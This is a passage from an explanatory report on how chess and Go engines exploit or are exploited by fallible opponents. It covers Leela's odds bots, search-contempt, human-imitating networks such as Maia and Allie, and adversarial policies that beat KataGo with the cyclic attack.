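More generally, Grill and colleagues (2020) proved in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the visit shares in this kind of search approximate the best trade-off between choosing high-value moves and staying close to the policy network's probabilities. The weight on staying close shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. If the network has learned which replies people tend to choose, a longer search gives that knowledge less weight and increasingly favours the replies they ought to choose.

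Deeper search also lets the engine evaluate its own moves more accurately and may find better traps. Against a fallible opponent, an engine could therefore improve at first as it searches deeper, then get worse once losing promising traps hurts it more than the added accuracy helps.

Muller adds that a mistake collects many visits before its average drops if recognising it takes a lot of search. A short search therefore tends to favour the traps that are hardest to see through, which are probably also the ones people miss most often. Positions that allow traps are also common. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) cites earlier work by Ramanujan and others which found that even grandmaster games are full of positions where a wrong move gives the opponent a fairly simple win.

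### Telling the engine that its opponent is weaker

Chess programmers have long used a setting called contempt to make an engine play as if its opponent were weaker. Birchfield (2021), in *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, complained that the setting inflated Stockfish's evaluations by about a quarter of a pawn. Another participant in the thread replied that it had worked very well against weaker engines, because a stronger engine has a greater advantage while more pieces remain on the board. Stockfish's developers removed contempt in June 2021, after failing to get it to work with their new neural-network evaluation, so titotal's Stockfish 14, released the next month, did not have it.

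Leela's developers took a different approach in 2023, described in *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*. For each position, Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The engine then adjusts these chances using two numbers the user enters, a rating for the engine and the rating gap between the players. A position that strong players would usually draw may become a probable win against someone rated 400 points lower. Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that the engine then plays more sharply, to a degree that suits the rating gap. For a game without a knight, the developers suggested a rating of 2700 and a gap of 250.

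Contempt changes the estimates at the ends of searched lines but not the policy network's probabilities. The developers therefore recommended searching at least 10,000 nodes (positions in the search tree, roughly the same as visits) for the full effect. They also warned that the engine would still find tactics too hard for a player of the assumed strength. In the invented example, contempt might raise the value of a refuted trap above 0.02, because a weak player could still make a mistake later, but a long search would still send almost every visit to the refutation.

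Even so, an early version of the odds bot did well against people. *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* announced a Lichess bot that played without a knight in November 2023. Kaufman's *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* reports that it beat an anonymous grandmaster 13–2 at a fairly fast time control. Kaufman credits its improvement to changes in the network, the opening book and the contempt settings, so we can't tell from the score how much contempt contributed.

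The developers later added networks trained specifically for odds games, but the bots continued to use PUCT and still got worse if they searched too far. According to Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, they played best with these limits:

| Missing piece | Best node limit per move |
|---|---|
| Queen | about 800 |
| Rook | about 10,000 |
| Knight | about 20,000 |

Extra search starts to do harm sooner when the handicap is bigger. A likely reason is that an engine without a knight can often come back through sound play and its opponent's small errors. An engine without a queen needs bigger mistakes, so it is weakened more when it stops setting traps. The three bots also use different networks, so the handicap may not be the only cause.

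### Freezing the opponent's replies

Joshi, an independent researcher, proposed a way to search further without making the modelled opponent stronger. The method, called search-contempt, treats the two players differently:

1. On the engine's own turns, it chooses which move to explore by the ordinary PUCT rule.
2. On the opponent's turns, it also uses PUCT until the position has received a fixed number of visits.
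3. It then records what share of those visits went to each reply. On every later visit, it picks a reply at random in the same proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

If the fixed number is extremely large, the third step never happens and the method works like ordinary PUCT. For games without a queen, Joshi's settings in *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero* freeze the replies after 28 visits. In the invented example, 19 of the first 28 visits go to the refutation and nine to the mistake. The trap's value then stays at about 0.21, so the engine keeps preferring it to the quiet move however much longer the search runs.

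Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent. The table gives the percentage of wins.

| Nodes per move | Ordinary PUCT | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

As ordinary search gets deeper, the win rate rises and then falls. This pattern fits the idea that deeper search improves the engine's moves but also strengthens the replies it models for its opponent. The win rate keeps rising with search-contempt, which freezes those replies, and this is good evidence that they cause much of the decline.

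Joshi doesn't say how many games were played, so the precision of the figures is hard to judge. If each entry covered 200 games, the drop from 35% to 25% would be a little over two standard errors, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Kaufman (2025), in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, also supports the drop, saying that the developers had needed to limit the search because results got worse when Leela's search found "too many potential good moves for the odds-receiver".

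The fixed opponent isn't a sample of people, though, and Joshi doesn't identify it. Using the same opponent throughout makes the comparison between search methods fair, but different people fall into different traps, and those who play the bot repeatedly may learn to avoid some of them. We can't infer from the 82% how often people would lose to the bot. We can't even conclude that search-contempt helps against people, because the improvement could depend on the fixed opponent's particular mistakes.

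Tests against other bots correctly predicted that the upgrade would improve play against people. When Kaufman announced it in February 2025, those tests had shown a substantial improvement at all four handicaps, and early results with people were promising. Joshi later reported that the upgraded bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

The tests against AI stand-ins may have exaggerated the size of the improvement. If we treat the win percentages as scores, search-contempt at 20,000 nodes is about 365 Elo points better than ordinary search at its best setting of 800. When both methods use 800 nodes, the difference is about 160. Which comparison is more relevant depends on how many nodes the upgraded bots used online, and the 150-point figure covers all the bots, not just the one without a queen. Still, 365 points might have been far too high a forecast of the improvement against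 people.

### When the trap is too optimistic

The modelled opponent's replies never improve once they are frozen, so the engine may play for mistakes that a competent person wouldn't make. Joshi gives an example from a game that Leela played against itself with replies frozen after five visits. A rook move would have kept the position balanced, but search-contempt chose a pawn advance that led to a losing position, with a value of −0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1. The network's initial evaluation of that position was almost exactly even. Five visits weren't enough to reveal the problem, and after that the modelled replies could no longer change.

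Joshi was interested in such positions as training material because they expose errors in the network. In a serious game, entering one is a blunder if the opponent can punish it. Risky play became more common in Joshi's self-play games when the search froze the replies after a single visit. Under ordinary search, most of the 100 games were draws, but with frozen replies, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1.

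The right number of visits also depends on the person and the time control. Kaufman generally loses blitz games to the bot when it plays without a queen, but generally wins with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a 2026 challenge against titled players in which a bot that gave up its queen for a knight performed more than 100 Elo points better at the faster time controls. Most of the slower games came after the players had gained experience against the bot, so extra time may not explain the whole difference. But a person with another minute to think will surely refute some traps that work in blitz, and a frozen set of replies doesn't reflect this.

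By December 2025, the developers had found a compromise. Kolby Mcgowan, who helps train the networks, explained it in the discussion Kaufman started. The search now divides its visits between ordinary PUCT, which prevents most of the blunders, and the frozen replies, which preserve the expectation that people make mistakes. The share of visits that use the frozen replies grows as the search goes on.

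In the invented example, suppose half the visits follow ordinary search and put 98% on the refutation, while the other half use the frozen share of 68%. The refutation then gets 83% overall, and the trap is worth about 0.12, which is only slightly more than the quiet move. The engine still chooses the trap. If the quiet move were worth 0.15, the engine would choose it instead, although with frozen replies alone it would have chosen the trap.

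The compromise has not solved the problem. Mcgowan says that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and then stops looking for tricks. One idea is to have a human-like network run its own small search at each of the opponent's turns. The modelled opponent's moves would then depend only on what that search had found, rather than on everything the engine had discovered so far. Mcgowan borrowed the idea from an attack on KataGo whose search models KataGo specifically.

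Modeling the opponent separately is an old idea in game programming. *CogniPlay* (2025) describes how Jansen changed minimax to use statistical knowledge of how an opponent searches. Later researchers took several possible opponents and worked out which mixture best predicted the moves they saw. A mixture might suit an odds bot better than a single fixed opponent model, because when a person refutes the first few traps, the engine has good reason to expect them to refute the next one too.

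## How much does training against human-like play change results against people?

Freezing the modelled opponent's replies helps against people only if those replies include human mistakes. The replies come from the engine's own network, and a network trained through self-play has had no human mistakes to learn from. In 2024, Leela's developers began using imitations of human players as training opponents for its odds-game networks. They first used Maia networks and similar ones made by others, and later made their own.

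### Learning to predict a person's move

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the first Maia networks. They have much the same design as Leela's network but were trained on moves that people played on Lichess, not on moves chosen by a search. Each of the nine networks covers a band of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and was trained on 12 million games. Maia plays without tree search because even a small search lowered the share of human moves it predicted by 5 to 10 percentage points.

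The researchers tested the networks on games not used in training, leaving out each side's first five moves and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Maia's first choice matched the person's move 46% to 53% of the time, and each network was most accurate for players rated close to those whose games it was trained on.

Stockfish, weakened in the usual way by limiting how deep it searches, matched only 33% to 41% of players' moves. Every version matched the moves of players rated 1900 more often than those of players rated 1100, and the deeper searches were generally better at predicting even weak players' moves. A weakened engine can therefore lose as often as a beginner while making quite different mistakes.

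Maia-3, the latest in the series, takes the players' ratings as an input, so one network covers every level. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that it matched 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original networks matched 51.6%. No network could get close to 100%, since two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Buffett, 2026) compares Maia-3 with two other recent networks, one of them Buffett's own. All three matched about 57% of moves in recent blitz games, while Stockfish set to the player's rating matched 24% to 40%.

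### Matching moves and matching strength

A network can predict moves well and still play at the wrong strength. Suppose 60% of people find the refutation of a trap and 40% fall into it. A network that has learned these proportions perfectly, but always plays the move it rates most likely, will refute the trap every time. *Otter* (2026) introduces another network that predicts human moves, and reports that this network and all earlier ones of its kind systematically underpredict blunders.

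One remedy is to pick moves at random in proportion to the network's probabilities, so that it falls into the trap 40% of the time. But this makes small errors in the probabilities matter more. Buffett points out that a network that gives strange blunders a 5% probability on each move will play about two of them in a 40-move game.

Human-like networks tend to be too weak against strong players. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested Maia and several versions of their own network, Allie, in 7,483 Lichess games with 2,412 people. Maia and a version of Allie without search were roughly even with opponents rated below 2100 but scored only about 12% against those above 2400.

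The researchers then gave Allie a small search that ran longer in positions where Allie expected a person to think longer. Against opponents rated around 2500, this raised its performance rating from 2136 to 2528. The share of human moves it matched rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have missed a difference of almost 400 points.

An odds bot meant for grandmasters therefore needs a practice opponent that makes grandmasters' mistakes. If that opponent gives away pieces too freely, the bot may learn to wait for blunders that grandmasters don't make.

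An imitation of a human player may make mistakes as often as a person does, but for a different reason. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where the chess model Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, whatever the rating setting. Retraining only the network's final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. The network therefore already represented much of what it needed to find the right move even when it blundered, whereas a beginner who misses a threat may not have seen it.

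This matters little in ordinary positions, where researchers can check the network's predictions against millions of human moves. But odds games start from positions that hardly ever occur in ordinary games, so accurate predictions in ordinary positions are weaker evidence that the network will make the mistakes a person would make in an odds game.

### Training a network to give odds

In the discussion that Kaufman started in December 2025, Kaufman and Mcgowan explain how the developers make an odds network:

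1. They begin with a strong Leela network. Starting from scratch would take millions of games.
2. This network plays White with a piece missing, against a human-like network with a full set. The sides never switch.
3. After 100,000 to 500,000 games, the developers train the strong network on the results and on both sides' moves.

Because the sides never switch, the network learns strong odds play for White and human play for Black. During a search, it therefore gives high probabilities to the replies that people tend to choose. If the sides did switch, it would train on both kinds of play for each colour and would probably learn a blend of the two. But the network can only give odds as White, so when the bot has Black, the program has to swap the colours before running the network.

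The value network changes too. In the previous section's invented example, the trap is worth about 0.25 against opponents who miss the refutation 40% of the time. If the human-like network misses the refutation that often in the training games, the odds network can learn to give the trap roughly that value before searching any replies. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* says that the bots no longer had to rely on contempt to identify positions that would be difficult for the opponent, and that they needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves.

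Some of the improvement may come from practice with missing pieces rather than exposure to human mistakes. Ordinary Leela networks got rapidly worse as the developers removed more pieces. When the bishops were missing, the networks seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses in their pawns. Practice would help with that even against a perfect opponent. To separate the two effects, one could train a second network from the same starting positions, with strong play on both sides.

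KataGo trains for weaker opponents without imitating people. In some of its self-play games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides are given this information. The stronger side learns to seek positions where a short search goes wrong, and the weaker side learns to avoid them. Since the same network plays both sides, any specific trick that works too well soon stops working. The tricks that keep working should be fairly general ways to make a game difficult.

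A Leela odds network lacks this protection because its practice opponent never learns, so the network can profit from quirks that only that opponent has. In KataGo's games, however, the weaker side makes the mistakes of a program with too little time to search, which may differ from people's mistakes. These games are also a minor part of KataGo's training, so its record against people is weak evidence of how well the method works.

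### Matches against strong players

The table shows how Leela's odds networks did in some matches against people. A time of 15+10 means 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds per move. The times listed are for the human player, since Leela generally moves much faster.

| Opponent | Missing piece | Time | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 |
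| Awonder Liang, slower games, 2024 | Knight | 10+5 at first | 0, 3, 1 |
| Awonder Liang, blitz games, 2024 | Knight | 3+2 | 6, 4, 0 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 |

Leela's match against grandmaster Lenderman was the first striking result. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares it with the best earlier result by an engine playing grandmasters without one of its knights at such a slow pace. Komodo Dragon had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten over three matches. Leela scored 83% and Komodo Dragon 33%, a difference of about 400 Elo points.

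We can't attribute all 400 points to training against human-like play, because the two engines differ in many other ways and faced different grandmasters. The earlier Leela bot, which used contempt but no odds network, had already beaten a grandmaster easily in faster games. Kaufman says the odds networks were much stronger than contempt alone, but does not say by how much.

Six weeks after Marcogio9's report, Liang played a match under rules that Kaufman announced in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. The first player to win six games would win the match, and Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *leela vs gm joel benjamin* (2025), all six of Liang's losses came in the ten games at 3+2. Liang won one of the other four 3+2 games and drew three.

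Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela when it played without a knight. When Leela later played without a rook, he lost again, 9.5–4.5. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the loss surprised Nakamura, who had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that strong club players and masters competed for prize money at a chess club, under conditions that ruled out cheating. Most played on real boards and entered their moves online. Leela ran on two home computers, one of which played up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games it played without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2321 against opponents who averaged 2166. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 12 of the 17 players were aged 12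 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings suggest.

In early 2026 the developers offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore the queen-for-knight bot over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organisers allowed an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games at the slower pace. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong outscored the bot, by 20 to 14.

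The bot used a network trained for rook odds because it had none for this handicap. So at least some of what a network learns at one handicap seems to carry over to another.

### Did tests against human-like networks foresee the gains?

Kaufman chooses new networks and search changes for the bots mainly by testing them against human-like networks of suitable strength. In December 2025 the queen-odds bot received a new, larger network that had gained about 50 Elo points against other bots. Kaufman wrote that early results with people "seem to confirm a similar (or larger) gain".

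That result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is thin. Kaufman reported it on the day of the upgrade and did not say how many games it was based on. Near an even score, a gain of 50 Elo points raises the score by about 7 percentage points, or two standard errors in a sample of 200 games. The bot averaged roughly a thousand games a day, so even part of a day could have supplied that many. The mix of players is harder to control for. If the people who played that day were 50 points weaker against the bot than its usual opponents, the same apparent gain would have shown up without any improvement in the network.

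One regular opponent, with about 1,400 games and a win rate of roughly 20%, replied a few days later that the bot did not seem any stronger. This is even weaker evidence, because a 50-point gain would only lower that player's win rate to about 16%, and nobody could notice that change without a long run of games.

The larger upgrades, the first odds networks and search-contempt, also made the bots much stronger against people, though tests with bots may have exaggerated search-contempt's gain. But all of this evidence comes from changes that passed the tests. Kaufman says that two other contributors have trained networks that failed to beat the ones in use. If one of the rejected networks would have done better against people, the tests ranked it wrongly, and the developers would have no way of knowing.

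Choosing the best of several candidates also makes the chosen one's gain look larger than it is. Suppose ten new networks are equally strong and each test has a standard error of 15 Elo points. The network with the best result will look about 23 points stronger than it is. Retesting it in new games against the same stand-ins would remove this error, but not an advantage that exists only against those stand-ins.

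Such an advantage is a real possibility here, because the networks are trained against human-like opponents and then tested against similar ones. Testing against several human-like networks may help less than it appears. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia networks for different ratings chose the same move as each other 65% to 79% of the time, much more often than any of them matched people. Part of this gap is expected, because each network gives only its first choice while people's choices vary. Still, the overlap means that wins against three Maia networks are far from three independent pieces of evidence.

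### Clocks, practice and draws

Human-like networks don't reproduce some of the ways people lose. The first Maia networks and Maia-3 don't take the clock as an input, and their developers removed moves made with little time left from the training data. Those moves often matter a great deal in games against the odds bots. Beating the bot in the queen-for-knight challenge took more than 70 moves on average. In a game of that length, a player with three minutes and no increment has about 2.6 seconds per move, and an extra second per move would increase that time by almost 40%. Kaufman's regular opponent complained that when only seconds are left, the bot makes a rapid series of moves that each need an accurate reply.

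Leela's developers estimate the effect of time by comparing the Jerusalem games with 59 blitz games against top-50 grandmasters, in which Leela also played without a rook. Leela performed at 2909 in the blitz games and 2321 in Jerusalem, a gap of about 600 points. The usual estimate is that people play around 500 points better with that much more time.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of opponents, because Leela also performs better against stronger opponents. It performed at 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem, and the gap measured from that figure is about 490. Either way, a developer who tested the bot only against an opponent that ignores the clock could predict its blitz results or its classical results, but not both.

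Newer networks can correct part of this. Allie predicts both which move a person will play and how long they will think, and its predicted times correlate at about 0.70 with people's actual thinking times. Buffett's network and the latest version of Allie also take the clock times as input.

People also learn from one game to the next, but the imitation is a fixed network, so tests against it can't show how quickly a bot's advantage will shrink as people get used to the bot. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, and credited the eventual win to practice against the queen-odds bot. Kaufman's regular opponent reported falling for far fewer stalemate tricks than before. A patient player can even look for an opening in which the bot goes wrong and then repeat it.

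How often games end in draws depends partly on what the players want. Leela is configured for an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so when the opening goes badly for it, it often allows a draw by repetition. In Jerusalem, weaker players tended to accept these draws and stronger ones to play on, which helps explain why Leela performed better against the titled players. Draws earned prize money there but helped little in the queen-for-knight challenge, where players had to score more than half the points. A human-like network learns when to repeat moves from ordinary games between people, so it may accept draws too often in one event and too rarely in the other.

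*Matilda* (2026) explains that networks like Maia imitate the play, including the mistakes, of the whole population at a given skill level. Earlier researchers adapted Maia to individual players and matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their moves, but this took at least 5,000 games per player. With about 1,000, the adapted network was often worse than the original.

### Who plays the bots online

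Results from online games against people may also be skewed by who chooses to play and who keeps playing. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) calls rated games against people the gold standard for measuring a program's strength, but warns that those who challenge an unknown bot may not be typical players. The blog post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers a bot that plays with various combinations of pieces missing. Its author wins slightly more often than the data would predict, and suspects that people who start winning stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on.

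This effect depends on differences between players. Suppose everyone plays until their first win and then leaves. If each player has a 50% chance of winning each game, people win half of the games overall. But suppose half of the players in a rating band have an 80% chance of winning each game and the other half have a 20% chance. The better players leave after 1.25 games on average, and the others after five. Together, one player of each kind contributes two wins in an average of 6.25 games, so the win rate across all games is 32%, even though the average player's chance of winning is 50%.

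The post describes other biases that favour Leela. The bot moves quickly, and people may copy its pace and play worse than usual. A commenter adds that people may resign too readily, because the games are unrated and the bot will always play again. The author guesses that such effects inflate the bot's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. A few people can also distort the results for a whole group of players, as one user did by playing more than a thousand games at a single handicap. Players who secretly used an engine would bias the results against Leela.

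Leela's developers correct for some of this in their queen-odds leaderboard. They estimate each player's performance separately, so frequent players don't dominate the results, and adjust for colour and time control. They can't adjust for people who never try the bot or who give up early.

In public challenges, the organisers also change the terms to keep the contest interesting. They added a second per move when the queen-for-knight bot was winning too easily. The next challenge began in March 2026 with two knights missing, and they removed the extra second because a strong player had just won convincingly with it. A participant in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* objected that blitz games prove nothing and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. The reply was that titled players are far harder to persuade to play longer games.

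The Jerusalem event avoided many of these problems, but it produced only 31 games at rook odds. A week later, the bots passed a million games online.

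## Why do systems trained against themselves keep weaknesses that people can exploit?

Leela's odds networks practise against imitations of people, but many game programs train only against themselves. In self-play, a program's opponents usually share its mistakes. If a Go program wrongly treats a certain kind of group as safe from capture, its copy makes the same error and doesn't try to capture such groups. The program therefore never loses one, and training doesn't correct the error. Ratings based on these games don't reflect the weakness either.

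Such gaps can involve basic skills. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. But *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) points out that it often misplayed ladders, a common pattern that beginners learn.

### When self-play leaves nothing to exploit

A system's exploitability is the best result any opponent can get against it, minus what that opponent could get against perfect play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy with zero exploitability always exists. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that some idealised forms of self-play provably reach such a strategy.

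Rock-paper-scissors shows why the form of self-play matters. If each new version learns only to beat the previous one, training cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Each version plays only one move, so an opponent who knows that move can beat it every time.

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a different procedure, fictitious play, in which each new choice is the best reply to the average of all earlier choices. Starting from rock, the next choice is paper. The average is then half rock and half paper, so the best reply is paper again. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper and soon becomes the better reply. Runs of the same choice keep getting longer, but the overall shares approach one third each. The average of all the versions becomes unexploitable, even though each version alone is easy to beat.

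This guarantee requires finding the best reply among all possible strategies, and Go has about 10^172 possible positions. KataGo's search looks for improvements mainly among moves that its policy network rates highly, so it can easily miss the best reply. Its developers also release the latest network, not an average of every version so far.

KataGo had played about 57 million training games when Wang and colleagues attacked it. A type of position that occurred once in ten million games would have come up about six times in that training. In positions that rare, the network has to rely on whatever rule worked in ordinary ones.

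Self-play can fall short even in small games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested self-play programs on Connect Four and Chomp, which computers can solve exactly. The programs played well but persistently failed to find some of the exact sequences of moves that perfect play requires. Training with more information from the solutions narrowed the gap substantially.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

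Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, but any opponent that beats it sets a lower limit. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an adversarial policy, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trains only on its own moves, so it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. The adversary searches ahead with its own network on its own turns. On KataGo's turns, it picks a reply at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network.
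3. The first opponents are early, weak versions of KataGo. When the adversary wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search deeper.

This method still underestimates KataGo because it leaves out KataGo's own search. Simulating that search helped in some tests but quickly required too much computation.

The first adversary used the early-ending trick described at the start of this report. A Go game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules in these games, stones still on the board count as alive, so a few stray enemy stones can stop a player from scoring a large area. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. But KataGo had been trained and configured to follow the rules the researchers used.

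With no search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. In a sample of 250, it won only three, although after its last move its value network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. However, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with just eight visits per move.

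The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, so the researchers trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

Go players capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

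KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
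| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo had the rule against early passing in the first two rows but not in the last two. The rule made little difference, since the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any person at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. With only 50 games at that depth, the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even at 58% KataGo would lose more than half its games.

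Training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and fewer than 2% as many games. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Finding the attack therefore took a lot of compute, but far less than building a stronger Go program would.

Deeper search helps KataGo avoid traps. A Go expert on the team picked out the last chance to win in each of ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But adversaries trained against deeper search set longer traps. In a sample of their wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to escape came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in wins against a shallower search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

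A separate group, Timbers and colleagues, used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits. This makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to KataGo.

### From KataGo to other programs, and to people

Wang and colleagues also tried the cyclic adversary on two programs it had never played. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponents.

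People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the same plan without computer help. The 14 wins in 15 games mentioned earlier were against a KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also beat that bot after giving it nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to beat anyone practically every time. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

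KataGo's creator, David Wu, had noticed the underlying misjudgement around 2020 or 2021. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo at the time and finding the same error in all of them. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before their study. The programs played ordinary games well, so there was little reason to worry about positions that almost never came up.

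Convolutional networks are designed to pass information across the board a short distance at a time, including signs of whether a group can survive. Wu thinks the method they learn for ordinary groups goes wrong when a group forms a ring. When Wu edited positions a little at a time, only closing a ring caused the big errors. A colleague also looked briefly at a KataGo network's internal activity, but Wu said the explanation was "definitely" not proven.

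### A cycle of three players

The adversary is a very poor Go player by ordinary standards. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly novice level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It may have played below its best against people, because its search predicted KataGo's moves and not theirs. The researchers doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much, since the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

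The results therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's advantage over professionals through a chain of results involving ELF OpenGo, which assumes that ratings carry over from one opponent to another. Their adversary shows that this assumption can fail badly. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It cites the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which wrote that before Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026, KataGo had won overwhelmingly against professionals who received two stones.

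The adversary's 95.7% score against KataGo gives it an advantage of about 540 Elo points. The researchers estimate that KataGo, with only 512 visits, is over 600 points stronger than the top human. If that person scored just 99% against the adversary, they would have an advantage of another 800 points. These three advantages form a cycle and add up to more than 1,900 points, but Elo ratings require the advantages around a cycle to sum to zero.

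The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that cycles like this become rare as play approaches perfection. KataGo's losses to a 17-kyu program are strong evidence against the hypothesis if KataGo is close to perfect play. If KataGo is far from it, the hypothesis may still be correct, but it offers little reassurance about any current program. We can't tell which is the case because nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full board.

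The evidence for the hypothesis also came mostly from programs on small boards and people playing ordinary chess, where we would not expect to find such an adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues did warn that training can produce very weak strategies that beat a chosen target, and suggested that cycles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people.

An early, much weaker version of KataGo held up better against the adversary than later versions did. As the adversary got better at beating the later versions, its win rate against the early one fell. The Go expert attributes this to the early version's habit of making many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do. Some of these moves happen to save the threatened group.

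### Attempts to fix the weakness

Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from these positions. Within months, KataGo was almost immune to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two defences of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often each program still lost to a cyclic attack when using 65,536 visits per move.

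| Defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's May 2024 network, trained on cyclic positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A Go program with a different type of network | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on hand-picked positions from earlier attacks, including an unrelated one that Tseng and colleagues had just discovered. In that attack, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones, then uses a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did less well against deeper search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the same network when it played without search.

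For the second defence, the researchers repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the earlier adversaries, usually winning more than 95% of games with enough search. But the last adversary found another form of the cyclic attack, using 26% as much compute as the defended KataGo. People would find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network apparently learned a separate defence for each one instead of the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

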